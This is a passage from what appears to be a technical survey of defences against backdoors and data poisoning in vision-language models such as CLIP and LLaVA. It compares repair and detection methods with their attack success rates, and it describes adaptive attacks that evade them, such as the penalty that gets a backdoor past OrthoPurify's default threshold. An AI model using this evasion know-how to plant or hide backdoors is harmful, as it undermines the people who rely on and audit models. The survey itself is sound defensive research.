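| Defence | ASR (%) | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
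|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Fine-Pruning | 71.3 | 9.6 | 29.4 |
| STRIP | 88.5 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Entropy filtering | 79.6 | 7.4 | 21.7 |
| Patch-based cross-view training | 53.0 | 12.5 | 38.6 |

The cross-view method did best on all three measures, but an ASR of 53% is too high for a model that people need to trust. The comparison covers only one attack and leaves out BYE, which had appeared eleven months earlier. BYE's much lower ASRs were measured on different models at twice the poisoning rate, so they don't show which method is better. Cross-view training roughly doubles the computation for fine-tuning but adds none when the model is used.

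### What happens to rare but legitimate pairs

The main objection to cautious training is that a rare, correct association can look much like a planted one. Suppose ten captions in a million name a particular species of orchid. RoCLIP's pool holds 2% of the captions, so on average it contains 0.2 captions that name the species. When RoCLIP replaces the caption of a photograph of the orchid, the new caption will usually be about some other flower. SafeCLIP may leave the photograph and its original caption in the risky set for much of the training. After 64 passes through a million pairs, a fifth of the data was still outside the safe set.

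RoCLIP's developers first reported zero-shot accuracy similar to CLIP's, but when they retested it in *Better Safe than Sorry* at a setting meant for stronger attacks, accuracy fell by an average of 9.7 percentage points across ten datasets. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, it fell from 19.4% to 5.8%. SafeCLIP scored 18.2% on ImageNet and gained an average of 0.9 points across the ten datasets. Its accuracy fell from 13.0% to 11.1% on types of food and from 3.3% to 1.5% on breeds of pet, but rose from 16.7% to 17.5% on species of flower. The objection is therefore much stronger against RoCLIP than against SafeCLIP, at least at the low poisoning rates in these tests.

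Cross-view training also lowered OpenFlamingo's caption scores on images without triggers. CIDEr fell from 98.9 to 89.4 on COCO and from 86.6 to 78.5 on Flickr30k. Both drops exceed 9%, compared with 7% and 5% for BLEU-4. Because CIDEr gives more weight to uncommon phrases, its larger drop may mean that captions became more generic, although neither score directly measures how well the model describes rare subjects.

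Diagnostic filtering can avoid most of this loss when it identifies the poison accurately. On ScienceQA with LLaVA-1.5, BYE's precision implies that it removed only about seven clean examples out of 5,600. With a checkerboard patch as the trigger, precision fell to 80.1%, which implies that it removed about 148. EVO-Detect lowered clean performance by half a point on average. Overall scores can still hide the loss of rare subjects, so a defender who needs the model to recognise rare diseases or unusual road signs would have to test those cases separately.

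## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

Someone who downloads a finished model can try to repair it by changing its parameters, even though they can't filter its training data or supervise its training. For a contrastive model, this usually means fine-tuning on data believed to be clean. Repair needs far less data than training from scratch. A set of 250,000 clean pairs, a common size in experiments on CLIP, is 1/1,600 of the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used to train the original. A defender may also scan a model before deciding whether to repair it, or screen each input without changing the parameters, but neither step removes the backdoor.

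### Removal and suppression

In an experiment, researchers plant the trigger themselves, so they can measure the attack success rate (ASR) before and after a repair. A low ASR afterwards shows only that the repaired model $f'$ seldom produces the target for that trigger. The backdoor may still respond to a variant of the trigger or affect a different task.

Removal is a stronger condition. Let $f_0$ be a model trained in the same way on data without poison, and let $\mathcal T$ contain the attacker's trigger and every variant that the poison made effective. The backdoor is gone from the model's behaviour if

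$$f'(q\oplus t)\approx f_0(q\oplus t)\qquad\text{for every }t\in\mathcal T$$

A repaired model should respond to images containing the trigger as an unpoisoned model would. It need not answer perfectly, because a large patch can confuse any model. Meeting this standard does not rule out a dormant backdoor, which is inactive after the repair but returns after a little more training.

Fine-tuning on clean data alone often barely weakens a backdoor, because the trigger never appears in that data, so no example contradicts the backdoor. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned CLIP model on 100,000 clean pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss, the attack success rate (ASR) of a patch trigger went from 99.9% to 99.8%. Methods for repairing CLIP therefore need a way to change how the model responds to a trigger that is absent from their data.

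### CleanCLIP and the effect of stronger training

CleanCLIP's answer is to make each encoder learn from its own kind of data. The backdoor links a pattern in images to a word in captions, and Bansal and colleagues reasoned that learning about images and texts separately would weaken this link. For each image and caption, CleanCLIP makes an altered version, by distorting the image or by changing some of the words. If $\tilde I_j$ and $\tilde T_j$ are the embeddings of the altered versions, the additional loss is

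$$\mathcal L_{\text{SS}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

It has the same form as the CLIP loss, but it matches images with images and texts with texts. The complete objective is

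$$\mathcal L=a\,\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}+b\,\mathcal L_{\text{SS}}$$

where the weights $a$ and $b$ are normally both 1. Each part does a different job. Using $\mathcal L_{\text{SS}}$ alone reduced the patch trigger's ASR to 0.9%, but it also cut accuracy on ImageNet from 19.1% to 13.1%, because the model began to forget which captions go with which images. With both losses, the ASR was 10.5% and accuracy was 18.1%. The ASR was 9.8% for a faint overlaid picture, 0.1% for slight warping and 11.1% for a clean-label attack.

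CleanCLIP also worked on a stronger model, the backdoored copy of OpenAI's CLIP. With 250,000 clean pairs, it reduced the ASR from 94.6% to 17% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The amount of clean data mattered most for patch triggers. On the smaller model, the patch trigger's ASR was still 53% with 10,000 pairs and 50% with 50,000, while 10,000 pairs reduced the warping trigger's ASR to 0.2%.

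*Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) found that CleanCLIP's success depends on how the poisoned model was trained. Many newer versions of CLIP use a loss like $\mathcal L_{\text{SS}}$ in pre-training because it improves accuracy. Verma and colleagues trained poisoned models with and without it, then applied CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs and a range of learning rates. They counted a repair as successful if the ASR was 5% or less, and recorded the best accuracy among the successful repairs.

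| Training data | Original loss | Accuracy before repair (%) | Best accuracy after successful repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | CLIP | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| 3 million pairs | CLIP + self-supervised | 17.0 | 14.2 |
| 6 million pairs | CLIP | 23.8 | 24.0 |
| 6 million pairs | CLIP + self-supervised | 23.9 | 13.1 |

On the larger dataset, removing the backdoor from the model with the stronger training reduced its accuracy by 45%. This is probably because the model had already learned to match images with their distorted versions while keeping its backdoor, so more of the same training had little effect on the backdoor. The two kinds of model were also trained with different batch sizes, which could explain part of the gap.

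These figures are optimistic for a real defender. Verma and colleagues tested the model with the known trigger after every pass through the data, so they could pick the best moment to stop. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could stop too early and leave the backdoor in place, or stop too late and lose accuracy needlessly.

### Why some triggers survive, and how PAR responds

CleanCLIP's effectiveness also depends on the kind of trigger. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) argues that CleanCLIP works best when the trigger resembles the distortions CleanCLIP uses. Early experiments mostly used patches or overlays of random noise. A model that learns to ignore noisy distortions may learn to ignore these triggers too. Stripes, triangles or a watermark remain after the image's colour or shape changes, so learning to ignore the distortions doesn't affect these triggers.

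The experiments fit this explanation. After CleanCLIP, a striped patch still succeeded 62.3% of the time, compared with 14.5% for a noise patch. Giving the self-supervised loss more weight reduced accuracy but barely changed the striped patch's success rate. Adding stripes to the set of distortions removed a backdoor triggered by faint stripes but didn't help against a watermark, so a defender would have to guess the trigger's general appearance in advance.

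The method that Singh and colleagues propose, PAR, uses only mild distortions and instead pushes the whole model away from its poisoned state. Let $I_j^P$ and $T_j^P$ be the embeddings from the original poisoned model, which stays fixed for comparison. PAR measures how far the embeddings have moved on average:

$$S_I=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^P\rVert_2^2,\qquad S_T=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert T_j-T_j^P\rVert_2^2$$

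It then rewards movement up to a threshold $\beta$ while the CLIP loss keeps matching pairs together:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\Big(\mathbf 1[S_I\le\beta]\,S_I+\mathbf 1[S_T\le\beta]\,S_T\Big)$$

These distances run from 0 to 4, and two embeddings at right angles are at distance 2. Singh and colleagues set the threshold $\beta$ to 2.15, so by the end an ordinary picture's embedding has a direction almost unrelated to its old one. Once both distances exceed $\beta$, only the CLIP loss remains and the model recovers its accuracy.

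This objective does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears. The CLIP loss depends only on the similarities between images and captions. Reversing the sign of every embedding would raise both distances to the maximum of 4 but leave those similarities, and the backdoor, unchanged. Experiments are needed to show whether training avoids such solutions.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR, %) on ImageNet after repair with 250,000 clean pairs. Before repair, the rate was between 86% and 100%. In the BadCLIP attack, the attacker optimises the patch against CLIP.

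| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | Vision transformer, CleanCLIP | Vision transformer, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 14.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 62.3 | 42.4 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Faint stripes | 61.8 | 0.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Faint triangles | 48.7 | 10.3 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| Watermark text | 42.4 | 18.1 | 62.9 | 37.3 |
| BadCLIP | 40.1 | 30.4 | 19.6 | 18.2 |

PAR did better in every row at similar accuracy, but it left several backdoors usable. A higher threshold lowers the attack success rate further but also reduces accuracy somewhat.

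PAR can also work with artificial data. With 250,000 computer-generated image-caption pairs, it reduced the striped patch's ASR on the vision transformer to 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for the same number of real pairs. However, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 50.0%. With 500,000 generated pairs, the ASR was 3.7% and accuracy was 48.0%. This would help a defender who has no trusted photographs, provided the image generator is trustworthy.

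### Reconstructing the trigger

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) tries to find out what a backdoor does before repairing the model. It relies on a link between backdoors and adversarial examples. A single pattern that misleads a backdoored CLIP model on many different images often pushes those images towards the backdoor's target. InverTune makes such a pattern, adds it to clean images and takes the caption whose similarity to the images rises most as its estimate of the target.

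The next step is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that acts like the unknown trigger. InverTune looks for a small pattern that moves images towards the estimated target while changing their appearance and other features as little as possible. It then compares the model's internal activity with and without this pattern, picks out the neurons that react most strongly, and tunes them until their activity is similar in both cases. It changes only these neurons to preserve the model's other abilities, and another term in the loss keeps the similarities between images and captions close to their original values. Sun and colleagues report that InverTune reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 98.4% to 0.5% with a tenth of the clean data that earlier methods used.

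If the estimated target is wrong, the later steps repair the wrong thing. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two backdoors that had the same target, "banana". When the trigger was a small patch, InverTune identified the target correctly. When the trigger was spread over the whole image, it identified "screen" instead and left an ASR of 72.6%. Giving InverTune the correct target reduced this to 3.5%, so the wrong target was the main cause of the failure.

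InverTune also identified the wrong target for BadVision, an attack that uses a faint pattern across the whole image. It chose "maraca" instead of "mushroom". InverTune searches for targets using a small adversarial patch, which evidently suits backdoors with small triggers.

### Probing without a target

GARD, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, looks for changes to a clean image that move its embedding as far as possible, and trains the model to resist them. It does this without estimating the target or reconstructing the trigger. In a preliminary test on 256 images, Wang and colleagues compared faint changes to the whole image with changes confined to a patch. For BadVision, optimising the global change raised the average probability of the target by 30.6 percentage points, while optimising the patch raised it by 0.03 points. For BadCLIP, the global change raised it by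 0.1 points and the patch by 3.4.

The probe didn't need to copy the trigger. BadCLIP's trigger was a patch 16 pixels wide in the bottom-right corner. The probe was 32 pixels wide and in the centre, but it still increased the target's average probability more than that of any other category out of 1,000.

Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, scaled to length one. GARD makes two altered versions of each clean image. For the global version $x^g$, it adds the change

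$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[1-\langle e(x+\delta),e(x)\rangle\big]$$

With $\epsilon=8/255$, no colour value changes by more than about 3% of its full range. For the local version $x^p$, GARD pastes a patch over the centre of the image. If $\mathcal P(x,p)$ is the image with patch $p$ in place, it uses

$$p^*=\arg\max_{p}\big[1-\langle e(\mathcal P(x,p)),e(x)\rangle\big]$$

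It approximates both searches with six optimisation steps. Training then pulls the embeddings of the altered images back towards those of the clean ones. For a batch of $B$ images and either version, $v=g$ or $v=p$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_v=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[1-\big\langle e(x_i^v),\operatorname{sg}[e(x_i)]\big\rangle\Big]$$

The operator $\operatorname{sg}$ (stop-gradient) tells the optimiser to treat the clean embedding as a fixed point, so training moves the altered image back and doesn't drag the clean one towards it. If the two embeddings have a similarity of 0.3, the image contributes 0.7 to the average. The full objective is

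$$\mathcal L_{\text{GARD}}=\lambda_{\text{cm}}\mathcal L_{\text{cm}}+\lambda_g\mathcal L_g+\lambda_p\mathcal L_p$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{cm}}$ is the ordinary CLIP loss on clean pairs, which preserves the match between images and text. Its weight is 1, and the other two weights are 0.8. GARD alternates between finding new changes and training against them, so it keeps testing for remaining weaknesses.

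GARD needs both probes. Without the global loss, it left BadVision with an attack success rate (ASR) of 36.6%, and without the local loss, it left BadCLIP at 99.8%. The patch must also be large enough. When it was only as wide as BadCLIP's trigger, the ASR was 6.6%, compared with 0.8% at the default width.

### How much clean data, and how clean

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the ViT-B/32 version of OpenAI's CLIP, which uses a vision transformer. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, %) on ImageNet. BadNets uses a plain patch as its trigger, Blended a faint overlaid picture, and SIG a wave pattern. BadEncoder and BadVision put the backdoor in the image encoder.

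| Defence and clean data | BadNets | Blended | SIG | BadEncoder | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| CleanCLIP, 500,000 pairs | 31.5 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 18.4 |
| CleanCLIP, 20,000 images | 99.8 | 33.4 | 91.0 | 1.0 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| PAR, 500,000 pairs | 41.2 | 0.1 | 43.2 | 0.1 | 19.6 | 11.8 |
| PAR, 20,000 images | 98.0 | 0.1 | 80.1 | 25.7 | 99.9 | 77.7 |
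| InverTune, 50,000 images | 6.1 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 55.7 |
| InverTune, 20,000 images | 7.9 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 52.2 |
| GARD, 20,000 images | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

GARD also kept the ASR below 1% for all six attacks on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and so in all 12 settings. It took 43 minutes on a single graphics card, compared with 93 for InverTune and 215 for CleanCLIP with its larger dataset.

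The rows with 20,000 images exaggerate how much the older methods depend on the amount of data. If CleanCLIP made ten passes through each set, it updated the model one twenty-fifth as many times on the smaller one. The smaller set also had only 1,000 different captions, each "a photo of a" followed by a category, while the larger one had varied captions from the web. Both the fewer updates and the repetitive captions could have weakened CleanCLIP and PAR.

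On ViT-B/32, GARD's accuracy was between 57.6% and 61.7%, compared with about 55% for CleanCLIP, but this comparison also favours GARD, which had trained on labelled images from the same 1,000 categories as the test. GARD's results were weaker when the task was to find captions that match an image, for which it used 20,000 captioned web images. Its attack success rate was as high as 2.6%, and for one attack, retrieval accuracy fell from 81.1% to 73.5%.

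GARD also needs more clean data for some backdoors than for others. The table shows the ASR (%) that remained after repair.

| Clean images | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.6 | 87.6 |
| 5,000 | 3.8 | 61.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 15.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With 1,000 images, GARD barely weakened the BadVision backdoor. A defender who tested the repair only on a patch trigger could easily conclude that 5,000 images were enough.

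Contaminated data is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues added images with BadCLIP's trigger and the target label to the set of 20,000. With one such image, the ASR was 19.0%. It rose to 68.7% with two and 83.1% with five. Accuracy stayed between 60% and 61% throughout, so it did not reveal the backdoor. Repairing a model with data from the source that may have poisoned it is therefore risky, because even a filter that removed 99% of the poison could leave enough to undo the repair.

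Two adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of GARD, did not defeat it. In one, the attacker repeatedly applied part of GARD to a copy of the model and trained the backdoor to survive. In the other, the attacker trained the model to respond less to GARD's probes. Wang and colleagues tried each attack with both BadCLIP and BadVision, and GARD reduced the ASR from at least 97% to below 1% every time. The first test was fairly gentle because the attacker simulated only two GARD updates at a time, whereas a full repair makes about 3,000.

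### Restoring part of a generative model

Two recent methods for generative models mainly address backdoors in the projector, which connects the vision encoder to the language model. Developers often fine-tune only the projector, in which case poisoned fine-tuning data changes nothing else. Both methods compare the suspect projector with its version from before fine-tuning.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, found that small disturbances to a projector's parameters increased the loss on clean examples more in backdoored models than in a clean one. They use this fragility in Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), which they published in September. Each layer of the projector produces many output channels. PSR gives channel $i$ a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and temporarily changes its output $u_i$ to

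$$\tilde u_i=s_i\,(1+\delta_i)\,u_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is a disturbance of up to 1.6% in either direction. PSR alternates between finding the disturbance that most increases the loss $\mathcal L$ on 256 clean examples and adjusting the scores:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{|\delta_i|\le0.016}\mathcal L(s,\delta),\qquad \min_{0\le s_i\le1}\ \mathcal L(s,\delta^*)+0.5\,\mathcal L(s,0)+0.006\sum_i s_i$$

Lowering a channel's score reduces the harm from disturbing it, so fragile channels tend to end up with low scores. The second term discourages PSR from silencing channels the model needs, and the last term pushes all scores down slightly. PSR then discards the scores and disturbances. In each layer, it replaces the parameters of the lowest-scoring channels, usually the lowest 30%, with those of the original projector.

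Liu and colleagues tested six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, using image captioning and questions about photographs. After repair, the attack success rate was at most 1.7% in all 24 settings. The unrepaired models had CIDEr caption scores of about 118 to 128, and repair lowered these by at most 4.7 points. The largest loss was in question answering, where one LLaVA model's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 26.6%.

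Some of the benefit comes from restoring any channels at all. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen channels reduced a patch trigger's ASR in LLaVA's captions from 99.4% to 0.7%, compared with 0.8% for PSR. Choosing the right channels mattered much more for Qwen3-VL's captions, where random restoration left ASRs of 16% to 68%. Restoring every channel of Qwen3-VL's projector removed all four backdoors tested, but it also undid the fine-tuning, and the caption score fell to 69.

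Liu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks. In the strongest, the attacker simulated all of PSR during training. After the actual repair, the attack success rate was at most 2.9%.

### Removing hijacked directions

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* introduced OrthoPurify in October 2026. OrthoPurify also restores part of the original projector, but it selects directions in a layer's input instead of output channels. Let $W_0$ be a layer's original parameters, $W_s$ the suspect ones, and $\Delta W=W_s-W_0$ the change made by fine-tuning. OrthoPurify uses singular value decomposition to find the input directions along which $\Delta W$ has the largest effect, and keeps the top ten.

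To estimate which directions ordinary fine-tuning would have changed, it then fine-tunes the original projector for eight steps on 64 clean examples and extracts the top ten directions of that change too. The resulting model is far from fully trained, but the main directions settle quickly. After two steps, the suspicious directions identified with this short run had a similarity above 0.97 to those identified with a fully trained clean model.

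If the columns of $V_s$ and $V_c$ hold the suspect and clean directions, the angles $\theta_i$ between the two sets come from

$$V_s^\top V_c=P\,\operatorname{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\ldots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^\top$$

An angle near 0° belongs to a direction that both kinds of fine-tuning change. An angle near 90° belongs to one that clean fine-tuning hardly uses. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, most angles were below 30°, but each of six attacks produced at least one above 70°. OrthoPurify treats every direction above 50° as hijacked, collects these directions in a matrix $D$, and removes their effect:

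$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_s-\Delta W\,DD^\top$$

For a small example, let

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The repair subtracts the second column of $\Delta W$ and keeps the first. For an input along the hijacked direction, the layer then gives exactly the output it gave before fine-tuning.

OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to 0% in all 24 settings, which covered the same range of models, tasks and attacks that Liu and colleagues used for PSR. The repair took 46 seconds in one timed case. On LLaVA's captions, it removed three to seven directions, which carried 3% to 15% of the change from fine-tuning. The choice of directions was important, since removing the same number at random left average ASRs of 37% to 71%. The method also worked when the attacker had fine-tuned the whole model. It was slightly less complete against BadVision, which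 changes only the image encoder. The ASR after repair was 6.8%, compared with a 2.7% rate of the target appearing by chance.

OrthoPurify also found directions to remove in models fine-tuned on clean data, so finding hijacked directions does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Removing them from the clean models did little harm in three of four tests, but accuracy on one set of questions fell from 71.0% to 66.9%.

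An attacker who knows the method can evade it at its default setting. The table shows results for an attacker who penalised changes outside the directions that clean fine-tuning uses. The middle columns give the ASR (%) for a patch trigger after repair with different angle thresholds.

| Strength of penalty | ASR before repair | 50° (default) | 30° | 20° | Caption score, before → after at 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
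| 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 112.7 → 112.2 |
| 0.10 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 122.4 → 116.2 |
| 0.25 | 99.2 | 95.3 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 122.0 → 120.3 |
| 0.27 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 123.3 → 117.1 |
| 0.28 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 122.8 → 116.2 |

With a penalty of 0.28, the backdoor stopped working without any repair. Below that, the attack survived repair at the default threshold of 50° almost intact, and removing it required a threshold of 20°. The paper recommends using the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance. This is sensible, but a defender who kept the default would have no sign that the repair had failed.

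### Whether the defender needs the original model

CleanCLIP, PAR, InverTune and GARD need only the suspect model and clean data. PSR and OrthoPurify also need a trustworthy copy of the projector from before fine-tuning, because restoring parameters from one that already contained the backdoor would keep the backdoor or even bring it back. This requirement is reasonable for a fine-tuned copy of a well-known public model. However, PSR and OrthoPurify cannot be used on a model whose original version is unknown, or on one poisoned during its initial training on web data.

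A defender who has the original projector could also discard the suspect one and fine-tune the original on the available clean examples. Neither paper includes this option in its main comparison, although it would show how much useful training the repair preserves. A model retrained on only 64 or 256 examples would probably perform worse than the repaired one, but a defender with thousands of examples might not need a repair.

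No study directly compares PSR and OrthoPurify. Both papers tested ordinary fine-tuning on clean data against a backdoor in LLaVA's captioning that is triggered by a faint overlaid picture. Fine-tuning left an ASR of 93% in the OrthoPurify experiments and 0% in the PSR experiments of Liu and colleagues, so the outcome clearly depends on details of the attack and the training. Lei Feng of Southeast University in China co-authored the papers on GARD, PSR and OrthoPurify, so their results don't count as independent confirmation of one another.

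### Testing whether a backdoor is gone

A convincing test of backdoor removal would compare the repaired model with one trained the same way but without poisoned data. It would run both models on triggered inputs from several tasks, check whether their answers are correct, search each model for other patterns that produce the attacker's target output, and measure how quickly each learns the backdoor when someone tries to plant it again. If the two models behaved alike on all these measures, there would be little reason to think the backdoor remained.

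Most experiments report only the attack success rate (ASR) for the original trigger, which can mislead even when the trigger stays the same. After PAR repaired a vision transformer, the model still classified 15.9% of images with faint triangles as the target. When Singh and colleagues used the same model to search for captions, the target appeared among the top five results for 91.5% of triggered images. The search test is more lenient, since the attack succeeds if any of the five results is the target, but a defender who checked only classification would have missed most of the problem.

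A model can also remain damaged when its ASR is zero, because ASR counts a wrong answer only if it is the attacker's target. Comparing the embeddings of a clean image and its triggered version gives some idea of the damage that remains. After GARD, their average similarity was 0.99 for BadCLIP but only 0.82 for BadVision, although both ASRs were below 1%. When Bansal and colleagues retrained CLIP's image encoder as a classifier on 50,000 labelled photographs, the ASR of a faint overlay trigger fell to zero, compared with 9.8% after CleanCLIP. But the trigger still moved embeddings by an average of 0.71, compared with 0.57 after CleanCLIP and 0.4 in a clean model.

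The main OrthoPurify experiments used 512 triggered images per setting. Even if none of them produces the target, the backdoor's true success rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. That might be enough for an attacker who can submit thousands of images.

Fine-tuning a repaired model on new poisoned examples can reveal a dormant backdoor, because the model relearns it quickly. Fine-Pruning, the older method that removes seldom-used neurons, reduced the ASR of a patch trigger in LLaVA to 0.6%, and OrthoPurify reduced it to 0%. After Fine-Pruning, about 50 new poisoned examples were enough to restore a high ASR, while the model repaired by OrthoPurify relearned the backdoor much more slowly. The comparison didn't include a model that had never had a backdoor, so it doesn't show whether OrthoPurify removed every trace.

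Singh and colleagues also tested PAR by poisoning a repaired model again and then reapplying PAR. They wanted to see whether pushing the model away from its new poisoned state would return it to the old one. It did not, at least for the one trigger they describe, a pattern of faint stripes.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run most of these tests on the hidden backdoor. They can instead plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and check whether the repair removes it. This would expose a method that fails on that model or with that clean data. But a hidden backdoor with a different kind of trigger could still survive, as BadVision survived InverTune even though InverTune removed most of the patch backdoors.

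## Recognising a triggered input when the model is in use

Many defenders run a model that someone else trained, and repairing it may not remove the whole backdoor. They can still check each input as it arrives. This check uses a single image, perhaps with a question, without training data for comparison and without changing the model's parameters.

A defender can either detect a trigger, so that the service can refuse to answer, or neutralise it, so that the model answers as it would have without it. If a detector raises a false alarm, a legitimate user gets no answer, while neutralising a harmless input may only make the answer slightly worse. Missing a trigger at this stage is less serious than missing a few dozen poisoned pairs in the training data, which can compromise a model. It affects only one answer, although the backdoor remains and an attacker can keep trying.

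### Contrasting descriptions for CLIP

Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, found that a triggered image's similarity to a category's caption changes little when the caption changes a lot. Their detector, also called BDetCLIP, measures this with two texts for every category. For the first, GPT-4 writes several sentences about what the category looks like, such as a goldfish's colour, body shape and fins. For the second, it writes a short irrelevant sentence, for instance about a busy street, which the defender adds to "a photo of a goldfish".

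Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, $b_y$ the average embedding of the genuine descriptions of category $y$, and $r_y$ the embedding of the caption with the irrelevant sentence, all scaled to length one. The score is

$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{y}\big(\langle e(x),b_y\rangle-\langle e(x),r_y\rangle\big)$$

The sum covers every category because the defender doesn't know which one is right. BDetCLIP flags the image if $\Omega(x)$ is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. With two categories, a clean photograph might have similarities of 0.28 and 0.16 to the descriptions and 0.20 and 0.11 to the spoiled captions, which gives a score of 0.13. A triggered image might have similarities of 0.25 and 0.15 to the descriptions and 0.24 and 0.14 to the spoiled captions, which gives a score of 0.02.

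Every term contains the same image embedding, so the sum equals $\langle e(x),w\rangle$ with $w=\sum_y(b_y-r_y)$. The defender can calculate $w$ once, before any image arrives, which makes the test very fast. But the test only measures an image's position along one fixed direction, so it misses any trigger that leaves that position ordinary.

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and tested the detector on 50,000 photographs, 30% of them triggered. The table gives the AUC (%) for each of three targets, averaged over four attacks. The three older detectors alter the image and measure how the prediction responds. STRIP blends in other images, SCALE-UP amplifies the pixel values, and TeCo adds corruptions such as noise and fog.

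| Detector | Target "ant" | Target "banana" | Target "basketball" | Time for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 42.1 | 45.9 | 43.7 | 4 h 14 min |
| SCALE-UP | 71.6 | 74.3 | 71.5 | 9 min |
| TeCo | 94.5 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 10 h 38 min |
| BDetCLIP | 96.4 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 3 min |

BDetCLIP did much worse against BadCLIP's optimised patch, where its AUC was 69.4%, below STRIP's 79.4%. Repairing the model with CleanCLIP raised BDetCLIP's AUC to 90.9%, even though the attack success rate (ASR) was still 90.2% after the repair. A repair that fails on its own can therefore still make triggers easier to detect.

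Detection also depends on the wording of the irrelevant sentence. When Niu and colleagues raised its maximum length from 10 words to 30, the AUC for detecting a faint overlaid picture fell from 88.7% to 64.4%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to find the best length.

An AUC doesn't show how many triggered images a particular threshold would catch. Niu and colleagues suggest using the lowest score in a small set of clean images as the threshold. With 100 such images, about one in 101 new clean images from the same source should fall below it. But a single clean image with an unusually low score could lower the threshold enough to let many triggered images through.

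### Changing pixels and changing attention

Another signal, available in generative models, is how the language model divides its attention between the image and the text. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (CVPR 2026) presents CleanSight, which uses this signal to detect triggers and then neutralise them.

The idea came from an experiment that disturbed backdoored models in two ways. One was to mirror, shrink and rotate the image by increasing amounts. The other left the image alone and evened out the attention that its tokens received. If token $j$ receives attention $\alpha_j$ and the average over all image tokens is $\bar\alpha$, a disturbance of strength $\lambda$ replaces $\alpha_j$ with

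$$(1-\lambda)\,\alpha_j+\lambda\,\bar\alpha$$

Changing the pixels lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of a CLIP model trained from scratch on poisoned data, but barely affected a backdoored LLaVA. Evening out the attention quickly suppressed LLaVA's backdoor, which stopped working at $\lambda=1$ even though the whole trigger was still in the image.

The researchers conclude that the backdoor in LLaVA depends on how attention moves between image and text rather than on the exact pixels. Differences in training make this plausible. Poisoned training changes CLIP's image encoder, which may therefore learn a precise pattern that rotation or blurring disrupts. In LLaVA, the attacker trained only the projector. The encoder had already learned to recognise things in varied conditions, so it probably produces similar features for a trigger and a distorted copy. Half of the fine-tuning examples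 were also poisoned, which may have made LLaVA respond to anything resembling the trigger. With one of the pixel defences, it often wrote the target text even for clean images. The two models differ in too many ways for the experiment to separate these possible causes.

In the middle layers of a vision-language model, image tokens normally receive much less attention than text tokens. With a triggered image, this balance reversed, as attention to the image rose sharply and attention to the question fell. For a patch trigger, the tokens covering the patch received the most attention. The CleanSight paper calls this "attention stealing". Rong and colleagues' BYE relies on a similar observation to filter training data by attention entropy, but CleanSight has to assess each input individually.

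### How CleanSight judges and treats one input

Let $\alpha^{\ell,h}_{q,j}$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $j$ when the last token so far, $q$, is the one looking back. For each head, CleanSight divides the attention on the image tokens $\mathcal I_{\text{vis}}$ by the attention on the tokens of the user's prompt, $\mathcal I_{\text{prm}}$:

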